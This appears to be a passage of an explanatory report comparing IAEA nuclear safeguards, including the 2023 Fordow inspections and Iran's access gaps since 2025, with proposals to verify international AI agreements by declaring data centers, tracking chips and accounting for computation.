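| Ground-penetrating radar | Buried tanks, cavities, and metal inside floors or walls | Reaches up to 15 m in dry sand or concrete, but sometimes less than 1 m in wet or clay soil (Jung and colleagues) |
| Infrared camera | Warm or cold pipes, sometimes even behind a wall, and hidden slabs or walls | Needs a temperature difference |
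| X-ray fluorescence | Which metal or alloy a part is made of, often within seconds | Analyzes only the surface |
| Gamma camera with laser scanner | Hidden pipes or vessels that contain strongly radioactive material | In 2009, a bulky prototype that needed from 30 minutes to several hours per measurement (Durst and colleagues) |
| Vehicle-mounted laser scanner | The layout of a whole site, including links between buildings | The Idaho workshop still wanted a practical trial in 2009 |

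Inspectors have to interpret the results. In one X-ray fluorescence test, Jung and colleagues measured 63.7% copper in a reference sample whose stated content was 59.0%. This is close enough to recognize brass, but it is not a precise chemical analysis. An unexpected warm pipe is likewise a reason for the inspector to ask what it is for, and it may be part of the building's heating.

Researchers demonstrated the gamma camera by hiding a one-meter radioactive source in a laboratory to imitate an undeclared pipe, and the camera found it. A working plant would be a much harder test because many declared pipes would give off radiation at the same time.

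In 2009 the IAEA was most seriously short of equipment and trained people. It had three of the indoor laser scanners, all the older model, and one stayed permanently at Rokkasho. Durst and colleagues estimated that about 40 of the agency's 250 or so inspectors had learned to use the scanner and that as many as ten had since left. The workshop proposed spending $100,000 on teaching inspectors to read engineering drawings and $600,000 on three new scanners. The IAEA may be much better equipped now. But even a perfect scan would show only whether a room matched its drawings, and an inspector would still have to judge whether any difference was important.

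### The change at Fordow in January 2023

The Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant in Iran used gas centrifuges to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope needed for reactor fuel and weapons. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so that the lighter uranium-235 separates slightly from the rest. Because one machine enriches the gas very little, operators connect many with pipes to form a cascade.

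In November 2022, Iran updated Fordow's questionnaire to describe a new way of operating two cascades, each with 166 IR-6 centrifuges. The cascades had previously run separately. Iran could now connect them as a single set, which would take in uranium enriched up to 5% and produce uranium enriched up to 60%. On 22 November, IAEA inspectors verified that the plant was running this way.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) reports that Iran changed the connections between the two cascades on 16 January 2023, after an unannounced inspection earlier that day. At the next unannounced inspection, on 21 January, inspectors found the arrangement "substantially different" from the one in the questionnaire. On 23 January, the IAEA wrote to Iran that Iran's failure to declare the change in advance was inconsistent with Article 45 of its safeguards agreement.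 Iran supplied an updated questionnaire two days later, and the IAEA examined it and carried out a DIV.

An inspection found the change, and the DIV came afterward to check the new declaration. The plant still had the same two cascades, the same type of feed and the same declared product. A count of the equipment would have shown nothing unusual, so inspectors had to notice how the pipes connected it. Frequent inspections also helped. Iran made the change after one visit, and the IAEA found it five days later. With only one inspection a year, such a change could have gone unnoticed for almost 12 months.

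Iran rejected the IAEA's account. World Nuclear News' *Four nations call on Iran to comply with its obligations* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that the November questionnaire already covered all the modes of enrichment. In an official reply published by the IAEA, Iran blamed a misunderstanding by inspectors. However, according to the IAEA, Iran confirmed that it had switched modes on 16 January and then provided an updated questionnaire that reflected the new arrangement. Iran may have provided the update just to settle the matter, but the update is hard to reconcile with the claim that the November version was complete.

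The IAEA also objected to the lack of notice. Advance notice lets the agency adjust its measurements and cameras before a plant starts running differently, but at Fordow it had to make those adjustments afterward.

Samples that inspectors took at Fordow the same month contained particles of uranium enriched up to 83.7%, well above the declared 60%. Knowing how the cascades were connected would not have been enough to determine what they had produced. Iran supplied an explanation and additional data in March. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2023), the agency found the data "not inconsistent" with that explanation and had no further questions. It also installed the first enrichment monitoring device at Fordow.

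### What design checks have missed

Other cases in Iran show that design checks are of little use at undeclared sites. The IAEA concluded that Varamin, a location Iran had not declared, was a pilot plant for processing uranium between 1999 and 2003. Most of the buildings were demolished in 2004. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (March 2023) reports that inspectors took samples there only in August 2020, under the additional protocol, and found uranium particles. DIV could not have found Varamin, because without a declaration the agency had no design to verify.

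A plant can also match its drawings and still be used for something else. In the 1990s, Iran experimented with separating plutonium at a multipurpose laboratory in Tehran. The laboratory is now on Iran's list of declared facilities, and the IAEA cites a 2003 report on the experiments. Iran has a complex of hot cells nearby for extracting medical isotopes. Hot cells are shielded rooms where workers handle radioactive material. Because similar equipment could be used to separate plutonium, the agency monitors how Iran uses the cells in addition to verifying their design.

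### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States attacked three on 22 June. The IAEA stopped verification when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. Iranian decisions then prolonged the gap in verification. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

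Inspectors regained some access, and by late February 2026 they had visited each of the 13 facilities that the attacks had not affected, apart from Karun, but none of the damaged ones. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped work a second time. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors were able to visit only the facilities at the Bushehr nuclear power plant between then and early June. On 1–3 June they carried out an inspection and a DIV there, and examined recently updated questionnaires.

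The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, but it no longer knows how much there is or where it is. It also does not know the current state of the damaged plants. Regular inspections would have accounted for the uranium, and regular DIVs would have shown whether the plants still worked and whether Iran was repairing or altering them.

Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspections inside a facility. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes activity at the damaged enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency could not confirm its purpose without going inside. The agency also regularly saw vehicles near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked for a DIV and an inventory check there, and Iran refused.

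The questionnaires for Iran's damaged plants describe them as they were before the bombing, so the IAEA has asked Iran for new ones. To resume their work, inspectors would have to examine those and then verify what is left of the buildings. Even then, they might not be able to reconstruct what happened while they were away.

The Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant is an even harder case, because the IAEA has never seen it. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and agreed to let inspectors examine and verify its design. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the visit was due on 13 June, the day the bombing started. In February 2026, the IAEA offered to start by examining the design information at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization and, if possible, to visit the site immediately afterward.

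Iran has argued that the attacks and continuing threats make normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The IAEA accepts that the situation is unprecedented but says that Iran cannot make its cooperation conditional on an end to the threats.

In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the tunnel complex. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran at a board meeting on 19 November to let inspectors return to the bombed sites. Iran had still not given them access.

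## The case for treating data centers as declared facilities

Some AI researchers argue that governments could treat large data centers much as the IAEA treats nuclear plants. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, housed in buildings that are hard to hide and impossible to move. Governments could list these buildings, inspectors could check each one against its entry in the list, and cameras and resident staff could monitor it between visits.

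### Large sites and few owners

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the AI industry is more concentrated than the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinate their nuclear export controls, lists dual-use goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield expects that regulators would need to supervise only 5 to 10 of the biggest companies. Belfield also expects that by 2030 one training run could need a 5-gigawatt data center. That is about four times Epoch AI's current estimate for Colossus 2.

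In Belfield's plan, companies would first report their large data centers and training runs to their own government. Auditors of the largest sites would then receive anonymized usage reports, and inspectors would eventually visit to check the reports and look for missing chips. An international agency would oversee these national systems and later try out its own inspections. Countries that did not join would lose access to the best chips.

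Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the basic inspection needs no new technology. Each country reports which data centers hold AI chips, counts the chips and keeps a register of their owners and locations. Inspectors then visit and look for a random sample of the registered chips. The main obstacle is political, because governments would have to let the inspectors in.

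### A draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turned the idea into a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

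| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from specially authorized exceptions |

Further training of existing models would be capped lower, at 10²³ operations. These limits are strict, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

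To enforce the limits, the draft would prohibit any concentration of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents outside declared, monitored facilities. It also sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers would just fit within the limit. One GB200 NVL72 rack would have about 11 times the allowed computing power, at Epoch AI's rate of roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents per GPU.

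The number 16 comes from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed. At that rate, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore complete a small training run, but a prohibited one would be impractically slow. The rule would also affect few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

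A large declared site can compute too quickly for occasional inspections. At the same rate, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 11 minutes, so the IAEA's five-day gap between inspections at Fordow would be far too long. The draft therefore provides for continuous on-site verification. The available methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and checks on declared workloads. If these could not rule out prohibited training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

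Much of the paperwork would look familiar to a nuclear accountant:

- Within 120 days, each country finds its covered clusters, brings them into declared facilities and submits a register. The register gives the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. The country updates it at least every 90 days.
- A country gives 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the coalition's technical body has to approve the move.
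- Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction.

Large data centers could stay where they are, under their current owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The low limit makes large sites hard to check. Suppose a site declares 100,000 H100s and inspectors look for 300 of them, chosen at random. If 1,000 chips are missing, the inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing. If only 17 are missing, just enough to form a prohibited cluster elsewhere, the chance is about 5%, and inspectors would have to check some 16,000 chips to raise it to 95%. Chips can be counted exactly, unlike plutonium in a pipe, but a small sample is still unlikely to reveal the loss of so few. Inspectors would therefore have to rely heavily on seals, cameras and control of the exits.

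The 120-day deadline also looks unrealistic by the proposers' own timetable. They expect authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 would take up to two years. Most of the world's AI chips are in the largest clusters, so the coalition would still cover most computing capacity early on.

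### What could be verified, and when

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by a large Oxford-led group including Harack and Trager, reaches a cautiously optimistic conclusion about verification. It treats checking a data center's equipment and checking its computations as separate problems.

They think an operator already has ample ways to prove what equipment a data center contains. Inspectors can check that the building matches its design and that the machines and their connections match the declaration. They can then monitor doors and other transit points. Inspections would be intensive at first. Inspectors would later return for equipment changes, random checks or challenge inspections, which the other side requests when it suspects a violation. This is close to the IAEA's design information verification (DIV).

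Rules about computations are harder to verify. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could do it today, but that a few years of serious effort could make it possible. Engineers would have to install verification hardware in data centers, and the parties would need a neutral data center that both had inspected. As the operator's chips worked, the hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that tie the operator to specific data without revealing it. The operator would later supply the data to the neutral center, where software would check it against the codes and the rules. This method would account for workloads, but it would still depend on inspecting the building, because an undeclared machine could do work without producing any codes.

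The researchers deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train one large model across distant data centers with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that work.

The first assumption means that verification would have to cover small data centers as well as giant campuses. The conclusion is more robust because it holds under these assumptions, but it rests on analysis of possible designs, and nobody has yet built and tested the full system. It is also not entirely independent support for the draft treaty, since Aaron Scher is an author of both.

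### A hardware inventory

Existing IAEA paperwork could also serve as a model. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviewed 24 tools the agency uses to evaluate states' nuclear programs and looked for an AI counterpart to each. She rated them on technical difficulty, the institutions they would need, political support and how soon they could be introduced.

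One counterpart is Krawec's "Hardware Inventory Report", based on the IAEA's physical inventory listing. In it, an AI developer or data center operator would list all the hardware at a site, including chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems. The report would go confidentially to a central authority.

Krawec considers the inventory a sound idea but rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand such reports. She rates a public database of news, company announcements and other open sources as highly feasible, since researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by AI companies falls in between. The inventory's low rating would change if governments created a body with that power, because it reflects the lack of authority rather than the technical difficulty of counting hardware.

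The proposed report would combine inventory and design information, which the IAEA keeps separate. One document could cover both because a data center's chips are both the items to be counted and part of the facility. But the report would describe the data center only on a single date, so inspectors would also need records of the chips that had arrived and left since the last report.

### Data centers in US export law

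The US government has already created an approval process for data centers abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended an existing export program to them in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). The bureau would vet an operator in advance, and exporters could then supply the operator's data center with chips and other equipment that would otherwise need individual licenses. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024), the program was closed to users in China and other countries in the same restricted group.

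The vetting resembles a facility declaration in some ways. Operators need a credible plan to meet standards for physical, cyber and personnel security, or a record of having met them. Under the procedures reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a committee from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments, and other agencies where appropriate, must approve each candidate unanimously. But the committee approves the operator as a user of the equipment, and the building is only part of what it considers.

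The program's current status is unclear. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule divided data center approvals into "universal" and "national" ones. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, which it never enforced. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that guidelines for both types were still in the regulations in August 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, which presumably ends both types of approval. The original 2024 program may survive, but the bureau does not mention it in the new rule's summary.

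The November rule still makes the data center a point of control. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to overseas data centers that remotely supply significant computing capacity to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls this an "end-use control" because the requirement depends on whom the data center serves. Data centers must investigate who owns their customers.

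These rules are a useful precedent for making operators disclose information in exchange for chips, but a weak one for international verification, because a single government makes the decisions and no foreign inspector checks them. They also apply only to exports, so they don't cover data centers in the United States.

### What the case depends on

The list of declared sites has to be nearly complete. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Power use explains much of this difference. At 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts before cooling, but 16 draw only about 11 kilowatts, which would be easy to miss in an office building. Scher and Thiergart were more cautious in 2024. They suggested that searches might find secret data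 centers with more than 50,000 chips, but warned against making such searches the main method of verification.

Both papers therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory as well as inspecting buildings. Factory tracking would do less about chips already in circulation. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16.

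The case for declaring facilities also depends on large computations staying within one site. If 100 clusters of 16 H100s could work together over a network without losing speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week, while a single cluster would need about two years. The draft treaty would count them as one prohibited cluster, but an inspector at any one site would see only a permitted number of chips. Belfield accepts that advances in this kind of distributed training would weaken the case for his proposals. Routine repairs also complicate inspection, because AI chips often fail and Harack and colleagues think an inspector might have to watch each replacement.

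Better algorithms would also weaken the size limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. To give the same protection after three years, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6, less than one chip. This is why the draft treaty also restricts AI research, which is far more intrusive than inspecting buildings.

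Finally, states have to give inspectors continuing access. Operators have good reason to hesitate, since Harack and colleagues know of no civilian AI data center that experts believe could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. For military users, they suggest a highly speculative alternative in which chips are put in a sealed shipping container, which is inspected once and then monitored remotely after the owner moves it to a secret location.

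Scher and colleagues also outline a more gradual route. The United States and China would start with joint statements and limited voluntary disclosures, then confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of their data centers each year and give notice of major training runs. They would negotiate inspections and binding limits after each government had some experience comparing the other's declarations with its own intelligence.

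## The case for accounting for chips or computation instead of buildings

A data center can match its entry in a register even after chips have left it, or while the chips inside run an undeclared job. Some researchers would therefore account for the chips themselves, wherever they are. Others would account for the computation, because a chip's location does not show whether its owner broke a rule about training. Many proposals combine the two approaches.

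### Why follow the chip

An AI chip can be counted, like a fuel assembly. It can carry a serial number or a secret cryptographic key, which stays with the chip when someone moves it to another hall or country.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips mainly because a state could split a prohibited training run among sites. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Even if this raised the cost by 30%, they think a state determined to cheat could afford it. Each site would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Such a site would be hard to spot, since the world has about 500 data centers with more than 10 MW, according to a 2023 estimate.

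Proponents of accounting for chips also think a rule about buildings would cover too much. In 2024, more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI, though that share may well have fallen since. Some of the buildings house classified government networks, and inspectors who got in would ask only about AI chips. Chip production is a much narrower target because fewer than 20 factories can make the most advanced chips.

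For chips already in circulation, the register has to start with whatever owners declare and inspectors find. Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to monitor data centers too, but to rely on them less.

### Why follow the computation

A complete chip register is enough to verify a cap on computing capacity, but most other rules require some evidence of use.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out what that evidence would have to cover. The group, mostly from the research organization RAND, started from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. Its framework applies to thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Organizations would confidentially declare their large clusters and what they used them for, and a verifier would then have four tasks:

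- **Accuracy:** check that declared jobs ran as described, for example that a model really came from the stated code and data.
- **Compliance:** check that those jobs followed the rules. An honest declaration can still describe a violation, such as training on prohibited biological data.
- **Undeclared jobs:** check that known clusters did no other large-scale work.
- **Undeclared clusters:** check that nobody has a large cluster hidden inside a known data center, in a secret building or spread over many small sites.

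If all four checks succeed, they rule out a large violation. But a cheater needs only one weak point, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest check. Several small violations could also add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

Their Appendix B.1 explains why they would account for computing rather than another resource that AI needs. It compares six resources by how specific they are to large-scale AI and how much space they take up. Inspectors can leave unrelated activities alone if the resource is specific to large-scale AI, and they can oversee it less intrusively if it takes up a lot of space.

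| Resource | Specific to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Only chips do well on both criteria. Electricity is the next best option, since a large AI data center often has its own substation. But an operator could spread chips out until no site drew an unusual amount of power, and it is hard to trace a power plant's output to all its users.

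These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and they support counting chips more directly than they support counting computation. A finished computation leaves no physical trace, so inspectors have to estimate its size from the number of chips and how long they ran. The case for counting chips is weaker at small scale. On paper, 100 high-end gaming processors match about 33 H100s. A limit of 16 H100s, as in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would therefore cover about 50 gaming processors.

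### Checking where a chip is

A location check needs a chip with a private key, a secret number that lets it sign messages. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server checks the signature and times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most this far away:

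300 km × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Signals in optical fiber travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum and rarely take the shortest route, so the chip is probably much closer than the maximum distance its response time allows. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area further. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its response, but can't make it seem nearer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

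Location checks could replace some of the chip counts in a facility-based system and reveal within hours that a chip had been moved to another continent. They would probably not detect a move to the hall next door. A chip's failure to respond would also be ambiguous, because the chip might be broken, switched off or disconnected from the internet for security.

Location checks are reliable only if the chip's private key stays secret. If someone extracts the key, another device can answer from the declared location while the chip runs elsewhere. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could withstand an attack by a capable state. They expect more secure chips to take at least two years to develop, and then more than a year to make up most of the world's stock.

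A quicker option is to fit a small secure processor beside an existing chip, in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take one to two years, and production and installation another year. Technicians would need physical access to every chip.

### Keeping a record of what a chip did

Baker and colleagues also propose that chips sign records of their work. This relies on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. When loading a job, the operator states whether it will train or serve a model and where in memory the model and data will be. The system software compares this description with the code and data, then issues a signed certificate that links the result to that code and data. Inspectors could test the model confidentially and receive only a pass or a fail.

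An operator might delete an inconvenient certificate. To prevent this, each chip could keep a count of its certificates that only goes up. Inspectors could also compare the time on the certificates with the time the chips were available, a check called compute accounting.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Certificates cover 4.1 million hours of training and 2.5 million of serving, and the operator reports 0.3 million of repairs and idle time. The remainder is the counterpart of material unaccounted for:

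7.2 − 4.1 − 2.5 − 0.3 = 0.3 million chip-hours

At a third of their peak 8-bit speed, the chips could perform about 7 × 10²³ operations in that time. This would be negligible under a threshold of 10²⁷ operations, but the draft treaty would require inspectors' written approval for a training run of 7 × 10²³ operations. Inspectors would also need other evidence, perhaps from power sensors, that the chips were really idle.

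These records would provide information that a facility-based system gets from resident inspectors and monitoring equipment. In principle, they would be as useful in a small rented hall as on a giant campus.

Another method relies less on the operator's chips. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training, and inspectors re-run randomly chosen stretches of the training to see if they get roughly the same results. The inspectors would need a separate cluster that both sides trusted, and further tests to catch a developer who had invented a plausible training history.

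A limited open-source version of signed workload certificates already exists, but Baker and colleagues do not expect current chips to be secure enough. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### How ready the technology is

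Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and rated each on a four-step scale. "Near-term" means that engineers still have work to do but need no basic research. "Requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. These are the ratings most relevant here:

| Mechanism | What it would establish | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are at a site | Currently deployable |
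| Chip registry | A chip's identity, owner and history | Near-term |
| Software location check | A chip's rough location | Near-term |
| Location check with strong tamper resistance | The same, despite a capable adversary | Requires R&D |
| Operation counter on the chip | How much the chip computed | Requires R&D |
| Signed workload records | Which job the chip ran | Requires R&D |
| Re-running parts of training | How a developer trained a model | Requires R&D |

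Accounting for chips is therefore much closer to being ready for use than accounting for computation. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to require the mechanisms everywhere. Ansari thinks this could happen by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one.

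The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. Ansari also argues that a realistic security standard would not require a chip to resist every attack by a state, as long as the attack leaves marks that inspectors can find later, much as breaking an IAEA seal does.

### Chip tracking in US law

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. A House committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The week before, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. In mid-November, the bill was still being considered for inclusion in the Senate's annual defense bill.

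The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists site audits, certifications by US-based companies and location queries through a landmark server as acceptable mechanisms, so the bill does not require electronic tracking. An August 2025 amendment from the House Rules Committee (2025) required "location verification" before export.

The March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act calls more broadly for a mechanism that can show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, and it still allows audits. The Commerce Department would choose among the options, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which might give a smuggler time to move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive.

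The US chip industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Even if Foster is right, verifying a treaty with a state that controls the chips and the buildings around them is harder than catching smugglers. The bill also covers only chips abroad, as the existing export rules do.

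### The reply from the facility side

Most of these mechanisms still require someone to secure a place. Inspectors have to enter existing data centers and count the chips to start a register, and technicians have to enter them to fit secure processors. A tamper-evident enclosure is useful only if someone examines it, and a trusted cluster for re-running jobs is itself a secured facility. Scher and Thiergart argue, in support of verification, that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

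Baker and colleagues treat cameras and checks of a building's design as supplements because they consider these measures too limited or too easy to get around. Tracking chips from the factory would help even if a developer spread training over many small clusters. But it also relies on inspecting random samples of chips wherever their owners keep them, sometimes with cameras.

For now, inspectors would mostly have to inspect the buildings that house chips to check the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence the quickest approaches to introduce, because they need no new chips or sensors. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, which suggests that a secret project could have many potential witnesses. The number of witnesses could shrink as AI does more of the work.

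### What a combined system would count

A system that used all these methods could keep linked accounts at five levels:

| Level | What the account records | How inspectors check it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Chips made, their identities and their buyers | Compare production with sales and deliveries |
| Chip | Owner, location, repairs and destruction | Location queries and random inspections |
| Site | Chips present, links between them and building layout | Counts, design checks, seals and cameras |
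| Job | Chip-hours, code, data and the resulting model | Signed records and re-running samples |
| Company or state | Total capacity and training runs that span several sites | Add up the other accounts and search for omissions |

Suppose factory records show that an operator bought 10,200 chips. Inspectors count 10,000 at its declared site and confirm that it destroyed 160. If the chips are H100s, the 40 missing ones would be enough for two clusters above the draft treaty's limit. The site's job records could balance without revealing the loss, because they cover only the chips that are there. If the operator instead spread a prohibited training run over three declared sites, no chips would be missing, and inspectors would have to combine the job records from all three sites to find the violation.

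## The case against copying the IAEA's facility-based method

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that AI might need an international agency like the IAEA, and arms control specialists soon objected. Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that AI and nuclear technology are too different. Stewart (2023) also advised against the model in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*.

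Part of the dispute is about what an "IAEA for AI" would do. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* describes an institution that would know where the biggest data centers are, make sure no chips go missing and no model files leak, and audit the AI systems. Unlike auditing models, counting chips is close to nuclear accounting. Several of the skeptics' arguments are much stronger against audits than against chip counts.

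### Computing is not a material

Inspectors can measure uranium long after it arrives at a plant, but a chip-hour is gone once the hour is over, whether or not anyone used it. Suppose inspectors lose access to a plutonium store and a data hall for a month. When they return, they can measure the plutonium again and close the balance. They can also count the chips, but they need records made at the time to learn what the chips did that month.

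Most computing is also lawful, and unlawful uses can look the same from outside. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, give the example of a model that writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a phishing campaign at noon and helps design proteins that evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory". (They disclose that an AI model largely wrote this part of their article.)

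Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the most direct critique in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and no scarce ingredient comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium. They also think AI's strategic value rises gradually, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position.

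The IAEA can judge a loss of plutonium against 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb. Accountants have no equivalent threshold for missing computing capacity, because its value rises gradually with quantity. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, for example, rests on a chain of assumptions.

Supporters of verification reply that chips can take the place of nuclear material. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of relatively few players. Horowitz and Kahn answer that smugglers already get around chip controls and that Chinese companies may eventually catch up. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. They want the United States to use that time to deny China chips rather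 than negotiate inspections.

A comparison can also be useful without being a blueprint. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works and found that many use nuclear history to explain strategy or to learn what would fail. Krawec's tool-by-tool review is a practical version of this approach. According to Hatz, Baker argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare early. Hatz also reports that other researchers see limits in the comparison because chips emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them, and because nothing in the nuclear world resembles the release of a trained model that anyone can copy.

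The objection is therefore a good argument against treating computation as a stock that inspectors can measure later, but a much weaker argument against counting chips.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Inspectors who can tell whether a state is cheating can usually learn other things too. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. They model one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. A deal that relies only on the watcher's own intelligence can hold if cheating costs more than it gains. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the condition is:

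[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

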